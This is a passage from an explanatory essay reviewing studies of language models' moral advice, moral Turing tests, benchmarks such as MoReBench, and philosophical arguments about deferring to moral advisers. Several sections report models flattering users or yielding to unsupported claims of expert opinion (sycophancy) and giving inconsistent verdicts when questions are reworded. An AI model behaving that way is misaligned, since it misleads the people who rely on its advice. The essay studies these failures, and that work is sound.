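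Only the online participants' choices clearly differed from an even split. Just eleven experts took part in this comparison, so their true rate of choosing GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The question was also about usefulness, which is not the same as moral quality. Someone who wants to get out of a promise may find advice on doing so gracefully very useful, whether or not the advice is morally good.

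Meincke and colleagues did not ask participants to identify the machine, but they cite an earlier experiment that did. Participants in that experiment could not distinguish ChatGPT's ethical advice from that of several professional sources, including The Ethicist, and they preferred ChatGPT's. This would count as passing a written version of the original test. Since people often recognised GPT-4o's advice in the other comparison with Appiah, success seems to depend a good deal on the materials and on how researchers prompt the model.

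### What gives the machine away

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) examined how people identify machine answers and whether they agree with those answers. The paper appeared in August 2026, but its judges took part in spring 2024 and its models are two variants of GPT-3.5.

Thirty people and the two models each answered 60 questions with a yes or no and a reason. Some questions had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Some were *impersonal* dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The rest were *personal* dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Another 230 people then read about 45 answers each, one at a time. For each answer, they said whether a human or a machine had written it, and whether they agreed with the verdict and with the reason. They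 were paid a small amount for every author they identified correctly as human or machine.

Judges correctly distinguished people's answers from the older model's 64% of the time, and from the newer model's 71% of the time. The newer model was easier to spot, perhaps because it was more pedantic. When asked whether to leave a man in need at the roadside to protect a car's leather seats, it began by repeating most of the question and declaring that this was "not appropriate". Judges learned to treat "appropriate" and connecting words such as "additionally" as signs of a machine.

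Judges also used length, spelling mistakes and the first person to tell human and machine answers apart. To see how much these cues mattered, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older variant's answers in simple language and fewer than 120 characters, with occasional typos. They gave it three human answers to imitate. Detection fell below 60% but stayed above chance. Judges still treated typos as a sign of a human author, even though the machine's answers now had about as many as the human ones.

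In the rewritten answers, judges also took words such as "save" and "sacrificing" as signs of a machine, apparently because they expected machines to weigh costs and benefits. The models did use such words often, so a judge could identify the machine correctly this way and still be wrong about its moral views. The models' verdicts were no more utilitarian than people's, and on personal dilemmas the newer variant was less willing than people to sacrifice one person for several.

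### Agreeing with the machine without knowing it

Garcia and colleagues found no overall preference for human answers. Judges agreed more with people than with machines on questions without moral stakes, and about equally with both on impersonal dilemmas. On personal dilemmas, where people might be expected to want a human adviser most, judges agreed more with the machines, mainly because of the newer variant.

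Yet for all three kinds of question, judges agreed more with the answers they *believed* to be human. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, and suggest that people favour humans as members of their own group.

The data are also consistent with judges having no bias against machines. The researchers did not tell judges who had written an answer, so each judge formed a belief about who wrote it while reading. Someone who finds an answer repellent may conclude that only a machine could have written it, in which case the disagreement causes the belief.

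Meincke and colleagues ran an experiment that can separate the two explanations. They showed people Appiah's and GPT-4's advice side by side and randomly chose who would see the true sources. Appiah's advice was preferred by 53.2% of those who saw the labels and 46.3% of those who didn't. The labels seem to have shifted preferences by only about seven percentage points, but that was enough to change which adviser more people preferred.

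People's expectations of AI moral advice differed more sharply from their reactions to it. A third group in the same study saw only the dilemmas and chose a human expert over ChatGPT 72.6% of the time. Aharoni and colleagues' judges also leaned against asking a chatbot for moral advice, a few minutes after rating GPT-4's answers above the students'.

### Is it just style?

GPT-4's higher ratings may owe more to its writing style than to its moral reasoning. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a Wright State University reply to Aharoni and colleagues, makes this objection in its title.

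Several findings support this. GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer than the students' and noticeably more formal. In the comparison with Appiah, GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than he did, which Dillion and colleagues thought could explain part of its lead. When Garcia and colleagues had the older variant's answers rewritten to sound human, the machine's advantage on personal dilemmas disappeared.

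Other results suggest that style is not the whole explanation. GPT-4 did at least as well as Appiah when Meincke and colleagues asked it to copy his style. In Garcia and colleagues' data, length and typos helped predict which answers people took for human, but not which ones they agreed with. The rewriting is also hard to interpret. Cutting an answer to a sentence or two removes reasons as well as formality, so the advantage may have disappeared because the shorter answers were less well argued.

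Aharoni and colleagues point out that style and content are hard to separate, because readers infer an author's meaning partly from word choice. In the robbery case, the phrase "personal autonomy" sounds more educated than anything the student wrote, but it also refers to a reason the student left out.

A better experiment would vary the reasons and the style separately. Researchers would write the student's reasons and the machine's reasons in both styles, then have judges compare all four versions. If the ratings followed the style regardless of the reasons, Wright State's objection would be right. The versions would need careful editing, since a rewriter can easily add or drop a reason by accident.

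Even if the objection is right, GPT-4 may still pass the comparative test, which requires only that a machine not be judged worse than the human. If polished writing accounts for GPT-4's whole lead, then without the polish it would be rated equal to the students and would still pass. It would fail only if its answers were worse than the students' without the polish. Garcia and colleagues' rewritten answers give no sign of that on personal dilemmas, where judges agreed with them about as often as with the human answers.

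### Newer models and longer conversations

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on finding options that the person asking had missed, as a good adviser often does. For example, the woman with the ailing father thinks she must either move him into a care home or keep him at home. An adviser might suggest a trial month in the care home, with weekends at her house.

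The researchers assembled 307 dilemmas, some adapted from film plots and others from situations that AI systems might face. For 164 of them, graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote one compromise and one alternative that changed the terms of the problem. The researchers compared these with the same kinds of proposals from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5. The models' proposals generally won in paired comparisons and met more of the criteria in expert-based evaluations. They were better constructed but somewhat less practical. For example, a trial month in a home may not be possible if the home won't hold a room for someone who may leave.

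The complaint about length applies less to this evidence, because proposals were supposed to be about 25 words or fewer. But a proposal can be more inventive without being more moral, so this is not quite a comparative moral Turing test.

Another part of the study suggests that the models' advantage may not affect what people choose. Participants saw each dilemma with its two original options and two added ones. They chose an added option 60.4% of the time when humans had written it and 62.2% of the time when GPT-5 had. Fifteen language models given the same choices chose the human-written additions 41% of the time and GPT-5's 82% of the time. The two sets of additions belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not be the cause of this difference. But the difference between the models' two rates is large enough to be a good reason not to replace human judges with language models in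 a moral Turing test.

None of these experiments let judges ask follow-up questions, which were central to the original proposal. The nearest evidence comes from general Turing tests. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports one in Finnish. The researchers had thought the language and culture might make imitation harder, but judges did no better than chance over 36 games. Stahl conceded that a machine that can pass the ordinary test could probably pass the moral one too. If that is right, the Finnish result counts against U2.

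This is weak evidence because it comes from only 36 games. The study scored a correct final identification as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an undecided one as 0. The average score was 0.03, with a 95% range of about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about two times in three.

### Which tests have machines passed?

| Experiment | Model | Compared with | Judges' preference | Could judges spot the machine? |
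|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | The best answers from 68 undergraduates | Machine, on 7 of 10 questions | Yes, 71% |
| Dillion and colleagues, first study | GPT-3.5-turbo | Other participants | Machine, slightly | Often |
| Dillion and colleagues, second study | GPT-4o | Appiah | Machine, except on nuance | Often |
| Meincke and colleagues | GPT-4 | Appiah | Equal ratings; machine in 57% of direct choices | Not asked |
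| Garcia and colleagues | Two GPT-3.5 variants | 30 adults, mostly British | Machine on personal dilemmas, human on non-moral questions | Yes, 64% and 71%; under 60% after rewriting |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3.5 | People with graduate education | Machine, generally | Not asked |

U2 is false if it refers to the comparative test. Models now several generations old have passed that test against undergraduates, ordinary adults and one professional ethicist, the newspaper columnist Appiah. One columnist cannot represent moral experts in general, and his readers want to be interested as well as advised, but he is a competent human by any reasonable standard.

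The evidence on the original test is mixed. Judges usually identified models that answered in their usual style. They did worse when researchers disguised the text, and they could not tell the difference in the experiment with professional advice. These results are poor support for the claim that machines *cannot* pass, especially as none of the experiments in the table let judges question a late-2026 model instructed to imitate a person.

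The amended premise, U1\*, concerns whether a machine's answers are as good as those of a competent human. Some researchers think that question is settled too. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that language models' moral reasoning is "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human". He may be right, but these ratings support only the narrower claim that readers like what the models write at least as much as what the humans wrote.

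Raters in these experiments had no independent way to check an answer. In Aharoni and colleagues' study there was often little to check, because nearly everyone agrees that an act like armed robbery is wrong. Raters were then comparing two explanations of the same verdict. They also had to judge from a few sentences which author was more trustworthy. Their scores on the ten questions tended to rise and fall together, as they would if each rater formed one general impression and used it to answer every question.

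One answer to one version of a dilemma also can't show whether a model is inconsistent. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told the same moral conflict in different ways. The verdicts of four models were fairly stable under superficial changes but highly sensitive to whose point of view the story took. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that models also tend to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when two questions are logically identical.

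Suppose the daughter describes her father's situation to a chatbot, and her brother, who wants him to stay at home, describes it from his side. The chatbot may agree with each of them in a warm, well-argued answer that any rater would mark highly. The siblings would have to compare answers to discover this.

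## Whether machine moral judgements are reliable

Suppose the siblings compare answers and find that the chatbot advised the sister to move their father into a care home and her brother to keep him at home. If both described the same facts, something has gone wrong, but they can't tell which answer is bad. An engineer can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, which everyone agrees is at 0°C. The care home case has no such reference point, because thoughtful people could know all the facts and still disagree.

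Moral judgements can be more or less reliable even when people disagree about hard cases. Some advice is wrong on any sensible view, such as telling a daughter to drug her father and leave him at the door of a care home. Researchers can also look for signs of good and bad judgement without settling who is right about the hard cases.

### Four substitutes for an answer key

- **Agreement with experts.** The machine's verdicts match those of people with a good claim to know, such as moral philosophers or hospital ethicists.
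- **Consistency under irrelevant changes.** The verdict stays the same when someone rewords the question, reverses the order of the options or adds a remark about the weather.
- **Sensitivity to relevant facts.** The machine picks out the facts that matter, and its verdict responds to them. If the father's oldest friend already lives in the home, the case for moving him gets stronger.
- **Quality of reasoning.** The machine considers what bears on the case, weighs it sensibly and reaches a conclusion that follows.

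A machine that gives bad moral advice could still meet any one of the standards of expert agreement, consistency, sensitivity to relevant facts or good reasoning. A machine that agrees with experts will repeat their mistakes, and this standard gives no guidance where experts disagree. A machine that always recommended the cheaper option would be perfectly consistent. Testing for sensitivity to relevant facts requires somebody to decide which facts are relevant, which is itself a moral judgement. A clever writer can produce a well-reasoned case for either side.

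MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from a philosophy laboratory, describes a study in which models were self-consistent but disagreed with one another. Researchers gave seven models more than 10,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared them in 87%. Claude's verdicts were highly self-consistent, but that doesn't show they were correct.

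Consistency does have one advantage over the other standards, which is that a failure proves an error without anyone knowing the right answer. Suppose researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions in two wordings that mean the same thing, and the machine changes its answer on 30 of them. Each time, one of its two answers must be wrong. So at least 30 of its 200 answers are wrong, or 15%. In general:

error rate ≥ (share of questions on which the answer changes) ÷ 2

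The true error rate may be much higher, because a machine can also be wrong both times. The calculation assumes that each question has one right answer. If moving the father and keeping him at home are both acceptable, neither answer is an error, but the advice the daughter received still depended on how she phrased the question.

Most researchers have relied on the first standard. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral abilities. Fifty-two compared the models' verdicts with reference answers from experts or the public, and 28 tested consistency. Only 23 examined whether models could weigh the relevant features of a case, and three whether they could tell when they needed more information. Nearly all the papers used cases in which an author had already selected the morally important facts.

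### Finding the facts that matter

Real requests for advice are seldom so tidy. The daughter might write ten lines about hospital parking, a lost hearing aid and her brother's new car, and mention the promise in half a sentence. An adviser has to notice the promise before weighing it.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested the moral judgement of six models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Each model read a short story and completed five tasks: identify its morally relevant features, say how important each one was, explain why it mattered, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help. Lay people did the same. Other members of the public then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each task.

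The first experiment used 12 stories from published research, and 590 people judged the responses. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five.

The second experiment used narratives from an unpublished collection, so that no model could have seen them in training. GPT-4o removed morally loaded language, and an expert in moral philosophy chose 12 of the edited stories, which mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. The researchers also added responses by professional philosophers, and 586 new judges made the comparisons. This time three models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features, and two of them, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighting them.

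Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. Its size is easier to see as a percentage. Their statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each system a score β, with lay people at zero. The chance that a judge prefers a system's response to a lay person's is then:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β)

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features in the first experiment, which means that judges would prefer its response about 58% of the time. Converting the other significant scores on this task gives:

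| System | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No clear difference |

Claude's fall from 53% to 41% is a real decline, but the models' performance did not collapse. Judges would still have preferred Claude's list of relevant features to a lay person's about two times in five. The lay standard was also fairly high, because the researchers used the best of several lay responses to each story.

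The experiment can't show why the models did worse. The new stories differed from the old ones in at least three ways: the models had not seen them before, they contained more irrelevant detail, and they lacked words such as "betrayed" that signal a moral issue. A model might do worse because it had memorised discussions of the published stories, or because it was poor at sorting facts. Researchers could separate these explanations by writing another set of new stories and adding irrelevant details to only half of them.

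The philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the five tasks, and this result is also hard to interpret. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps it does and the judges, who had no such training, couldn't see the difference. If the judges couldn't recognise expert work, their verdicts on the models are less informative too. Lay ratings of machine advice in moral Turing tests have the same weakness.

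On the other tasks, none of the models differed significantly from lay people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching clear conclusions, and Gemini was better than lay people at saying what further information was needed. A user can therefore get more from such a model by working out what matters herself. If the daughter mentions the promise in her first line, the model doesn't have to do the step at which these models were weakest. But this only helps if she already knows what matters, and people often ask for advice because they don't.

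### Scoring answers against philosophers' criteria

*MoReBench* (2025) tries to measure the quality of reasoning directly. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, wrote scoring criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, for instance on whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend cooked, and in others an AI system has to act. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria in all, at least 20 for each dilemma, and gave each a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental).

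The scoring works as follows. Suppose an expert had written only four criteria for the care home case:

| Criterion | Weight | Did the answer do this? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the promise into account | +3 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Asks what the father wants now | +2 | No | 0 of 2 |
| Considers the effect on the son | +1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Suggests tricking the father into going | −3 | No | 3 of 3 |

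The answer earns 7 of 9 points, or 78%. It could have recommended either option. To check that the real criteria were equally neutral, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored about the same.

Fourteen models took the test, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. An automated judge graded the reasoning each model produced before its final answer. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. (The paper's text gives an average of 41.5% for weighing, which doesn't match its model-by-model results.) Scores were not clearly related to the models' performance on mathematics and coding tests.

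In one dilemma, set two weeks before a championship, an AI chess tutor's pupils had stopped thinking for themselves. One criterion required a model's reasoning to connect the pupils' stunted thinking with worse tournament results. GPT-5-mini's response made this connection, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's noted the coaches' and parents' perspectives without mentioning that the pupils might lose.

Gemini's low scores need to be read with some caution because the companies that make closed models usually publish only a summary of the reasoning, which can omit points the model considered. Smaller models also often outscored larger ones from the same company, and the researchers suspect this is because small models spell out more of their steps.

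### Why two philosophers blamed the test

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar argued in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that MoReBench had underestimated the models. Lazar had also worked on Kilov and colleagues' study, which reached a more pessimistic conclusion.

Their main complaint was that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. The philosophers wrote scoring criteria and tried to list everything a good answer might contain, while the models answered the question by picking a line of argument and leaving things out, as a human adviser would. The daughter would probably not want a friend to reply with 23 considerations.

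Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. An automated judge then checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in the models' lists.

| Model | Philosophers' points captured when writing criteria | Score for open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
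| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' lists. Many of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom, such as suggesting workable steps or separating facts from assumptions. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not count as moral considerations.

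Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the philosophers' criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, each criterion should describe something most good answers would include. By their count, 44% of the criteria broke this rule, often by combining several demands or requiring a particular line of argument. After GPT-5.4 rewrote those criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the rewrites, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

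This is good evidence that the models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, but weaker evidence that the original scores were unfair. Broader criteria are easier to satisfy, so anybody's score would have risen, and the two models that revised the criteria were among those being graded. Suppose a philosopher had required an answer to explain how far the daughter's promise still binds her, given that her father made her give it before he was ill. If the revised criterion required only that the answer consider the promise, scores would rise because the difficult part had been removed.

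The small models' results also suggest that writing criteria is too easy a test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but its open-ended answers scored 18 points lower. Either it reasons about morality as well as a much larger model but writes worse answers, or listing considerations takes less skill than using them.

### From a list to a decision

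A complete list of relevant considerations doesn't settle what to do. The daughter's promise, her exhaustion, her father's falls and her son's needs would all appear in a good argument for moving her father and in a good argument for keeping him at home. The arguments differ in the weight assigned to each consideration and in the conclusions drawn.

Zhu and Lazar distinguish four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. Their experiment with lists bears on the first two. They think the rewritten criteria also support the third, but they concede that scoring by criteria can't establish the fourth, because it doesn't check whether the argument is valid or the conclusion reasonable. They also had no human answers to the same dilemmas for comparison, so it is unclear whether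 a score of 70% is better or worse than a competent person's.

One way to test weighing would be to change the strength of one consideration while keeping the list of considerations the same. In one version of the care home case, the father was in tears after visiting his own mother in a home when he made his daughter promise. In another, he asked for the promise lightly over lunch and never mentioned it again. The promise should count for more in the first version. A model that gave it equal weight in both could identify the relevant considerations but not weigh them correctly.

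### "No" to both questions

A model that weighs considerations well should also reach the same decision however someone phrases the question. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that several models did not. They compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, some about assisted suicide and whistleblowing. Dolan reports that the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. The models also leaned towards answering "no".

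These two biases can work together or against each other. If the daughter asks "Should I move him?", both push the model towards "no". If she asks "Should I turn down the room?", the preference for inaction favours "yes", because turning down the room leaves things as they are. The lean towards "no" favours moving him. If that lean is strong enough, the model will tell her not to move him and not to turn down the room.

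The human participants did not lean towards "no", and their answers changed much less than the models' did when the researchers reworded the dilemmas, though people aren't perfectly consistent either and many also prefer inaction. The same contrast appeared with everyday conflicts from Reddit. The models were worse than ordinary people on this kind of consistency, which matters for the amended premise U1\* because it requires a machine's answers to be as good as a competent human's.

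The biases may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with only the initial training on text, one trained as a chatbot, and one trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed both biases strongly. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training a model towards what its company and users considered good chatbot behaviour. That is plausible, since a rater who sees only one wording of a question can find the answer sensible without noticing that it contradicts the answer to another wording.

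Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views were invalid because the way researchers presented the options had distorted the answers.

### Bad smells and pleasant picnics

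Irrelevant events can also influence human moral judgement. Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute some of these experiments. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in models by placing short stories about unrelated events, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. They mainly tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B).

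On difficult dilemmas, the stories changed a model's probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. The stories also affected some easy cases, where one option was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring them. After an unpleasant story, Llama's probability of choosing the right option fell by 30 points on average.

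No model was more than 9 points less likely to choose rightly after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one, so at least 20 points of Llama's 30-point fall came from adding any story, unpleasant or not. The story's mood clearly mattered in the experiment where Gemma judged other people's conduct. An unpleasant story made Gemma 48 points more likely to call an action wrong than no story did, and 53 points more likely than a neutral story did.

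A model can become less likely to recommend the right action and still usually recommend it, as when the probability falls from 95% to 75%. The effects were also smaller for GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly reports that smaller models changed their moral ratings more than larger ones did when a narrator expressed emotions unrelated to the act in question.

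Shaw and colleagues told the models to ignore irrelevant context, but this did not help consistently and made two of the small models worse. Letting Qwen reason before it answered also made little difference. In one case, its reasoning used an earlier story about a messy roommate to infer the user's mood and, from that, to predict what the user was likely to do, which is a reasonable task but not the one the researchers had set.

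People who ask for moral advice are often upset, and they say so. Unlike a stranger's picnic, their distress can be relevant. If the daughter writes that she cried in the car park this morning, a good adviser should take that as evidence of how close she is to collapse, but it is difficult to keep it from affecting the advice in any other way.

### Giving way to pressure

Suppose the chatbot recommends the move, and the brother replies that every expert he has read disagrees. He gives no reasons and names nobody. A good adviser might ask who the experts are or recheck the argument, but should not simply change the recommendation.

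*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Each model answered questions with two options, then answered them again with a note saying that experts, or a large majority of people, had chosen a particular option. The note gave no argument, and the option it named sometimes matched the dataset's answer key and sometimes did not.

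To find out whether models yielded only when they should, Kim and Flanigan calculated a ratio:

A = (share of wrong answers that a helpful note corrected) ÷ (share of right answers that a misleading note overturned)

A ratio above 1 means that a model gives way more readily when it is wrong than when it is right. With the most strongly worded notes, the average ratio was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. On moral questions, helpful notes corrected 36.8% of the wrong answers, and misleading notes overturned 37.1% of the right ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models did not distinguish moral pressure towards the right answer from moral pressure towards the wrong one.

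But the same result would appear if the models had been guessing. Before any pressure, their moral answers matched the key only 50.3% of the time, and guessing between two options gives 50%. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the key, its "right" and "wrong" answers are two random groups, and a note that contradicts the model will change about the same share of each, however good the model's moral judgement may be. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, which is odd for a model whose moral advice people had preferred to Appiah's. The format of the questions may explain the low score. Whatever the cause, the experiment can't show how models respond to pressure when they start with a good answer.

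An anonymous one-sentence note appealing to expert opinion led language models to change over a third of their moral answers on average, though the rate varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B changed about 11% of its answers and GPT-4o about 14%, while GPT-4o-mini changed roughly 65%. Some change is reasonable because expert opinion can be evidence, but an anonymous note is poor evidence that any experts were consulted.

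Asking the models to reason briefly before answering made them follow the note more often, in about 51% of cases. The reasoning often incorporated the note. In one example, a model argued that staying up late to help one's boss was morally acceptable because people commonly accept it. An instruction not to conform to outside opinion cut the rate to about 17%, but it reduced helpful changes as much as harmful ones.

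This behaviour is closely related to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, the pressure came from supposed experts and majorities rather than from the user's own wishes. The brother in the example applies both kinds of pressure.

The most recent large commercial model in the experiments on wording, distraction and pressure described here was GPT-4.1, from 2025. Larger models resisted some distractions better, so the models people use in late 2026 may be steadier. Greater capability alone may not remove the biases, though, if chatbot training causes some of them.

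### Right answers for the right reasons

Even a model that has passed every test so far might fail on the next case. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence also requires producing them for the right reasons.

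Suppose two chatbots both advise a daughter to ask her father what he wants, one because his wishes matter and the other because advice columns about ageing parents usually recommend it. Their advice might differ if the father had forgotten that his wife is dead and would have to be told again before he could make the choice. The first chatbot might look for a gentler way to learn what he wants, while the second would still tell his daughter to ask him.

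The explanation a model gives after a moral verdict may be a poor guide to what produced that verdict. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models 640 versions of a dilemma about a driverless car with failed brakes. When the models reasoned before deciding, their reasoning appealed more to duties and fairness. When they decided first and explained afterwards, their explanations appealed more to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved.

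A model's general principles also do not always predict its particular judgements. MINT's overview describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered one questionnaire about abstract moral values and another about concrete cases. The values they endorsed explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in their judgements of cases, compared with between 17% and 38% for people, who were not very consistent either.

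Haas and colleagues call for two kinds of test, one that tries to make a seemingly competent model fail and another that looks for positive evidence of competence. The care home case could be used for both. An adversarial test would keep every familiar feature of the case but change one fact so that the usual advice becomes wrong. A confirmatory test would check whether the model's verdict shifts by about the right amount as the promise becomes more or less serious. Haas and colleagues also note that a system used all over the world has to handle reasonable differences in moral views, so a test can't treat one culture's answer as the only acceptable one.

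Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and co-author of the roadmap, uses a much harder case than the daughter's. According to the university, he and his co-authors think people need evidence of competence before they rely on a model to decide who receives an organ transplant. Competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale.

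Good performance may be enough for a program as narrow as MedEthEx, because its designers could check its answer to every possible case. Nobody can do that for a general chatbot, because a user may describe a situation that no tester has thought of.

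## What is wrong with taking moral answers on trust

Many philosophers think something is wrong with deferring to a moral adviser even when the adviser is reliable and the person deferring knows it. Philosophers have mostly argued about this case, which is harder than the case of an unreliable chatbot, where the reason not to defer is obvious.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) illustrates the contrast behind this debate, between taking scientific claims on trust and taking moral ones. When a prominent physicist says that there are more than four phases of matter, people believe it without checking that Bose–Einstein condensates exist, and nobody minds. Taking a friend's word that eating meat is wrong seems odd by comparison.

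One simple explanation is that there are no moral facts for an expert to know. According to *emotivism*, a moral statement only expresses the speaker's feelings, so taking a moral belief from a friend makes as little sense as taking her word that you like olives. *Moral realists*, who think that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, have a harder time explaining what is wrong with moral deference, because if such facts exist, some people should be better at discovering them than others. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argued that on a realist view moral deference should therefore seem "no more peculiar than deference about scientific matters or geography".

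But denying moral facts doesn't explain the oddity well. Hills points out that someone who thinks there is no moral truth should stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas people who are uneasy about deference think it important to make up their own minds. Sliwa (*In defense of moral testimony*, 2012) adds that emotivism struggles to account for moral disagreement, and that more sophisticated theories of the same family leave room for learning moral norms from other people. The main arguments about deference therefore assume that people can know some moral truths.

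The critics accept that deference is sometimes acceptable. Young children have to defer, and so do adults who have no time to think in an emergency. Howell compares deference to using a flathead screwdriver because there is no Phillips to hand. It may be the right thing to do, but it would have been better to have a Phillips.

### Knowing whom to trust

McGrath's own explanation concerns evidence. As Sliwa presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

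1. To take a belief from someone else, you need reason to think that person is a reliable judge of the matter.
2. You normally get such a reason by comparing the person's answers with facts you can find out independently.
3. Nobody has independent access to moral facts. You can check a moral answer only by doing more moral reasoning of your own.
4. So it is hard to get clear evidence that anyone is an unusually reliable moral judge.

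The daughter with the ailing father can check a forecast of rain by looking out of the window the next day. She has no similar way to check a friend's view that it is permissible to break her promise to her father. If she can check the friend's moral answers herself, she doesn't seem to need them, and if she can't, she doesn't know whether they are any good.

Howell thinks there are ways out of this dilemma. The daughter may be a good judge of questions about money and honesty, see that her friend gets those right, and so trust him about the care of the dying. She may also rely on other people's word that he has good judgement, which is how most people come to trust scientists.

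Sliwa's more damaging reply is that the lack of an independent check gives the daughter as much reason to doubt her own judgement as the friend's, so it can't explain why she should prefer her own. People also trust one another's eyesight and arithmetic, although they can check them only by using eyes and arithmetic. *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony* (2019) argues that all the major theories of how people learn from what others tell them support the conclusion that moral and non-moral claims do not differ in principle.

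Howell also gives an example in which doubts about the adviser seem irrelevant. A woman with amnesia has forgotten her values and learns that she used to think abortion was wrong. She has no particular reason to think her judgement was worse then than it is now. Yet it would be strange for her to adopt the belief again merely because she once held it, though it would be sensible for her to trust her former self about her husband's name.

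McGrath's argument has more force against a machine. Howell's first way out assumes that someone who judges well on one kind of question will judge well on the next. That is reasonable to assume about an old friend, but it is risky with a model, whose verdict may change when the daughter rewords her question. Recommendations also help less, because most people who recommend a chatbot know only that its answers look sensible.

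Sliwa herself argues against settling controversial questions by deferring to someone else. In an example from Hills, Eleanor takes a friend's word about eating meat. If she had asked another equally sensible friend, she might have come to believe the opposite. Sliwa compares her to the owner of a supposed Monet, who can't settle whether it is authentic by picking one expert when the experts disagree. The choice of chatbot can be just as arbitrary, since models give widely different answers about who is to blame in an ordinary quarrel.

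### Knowing why

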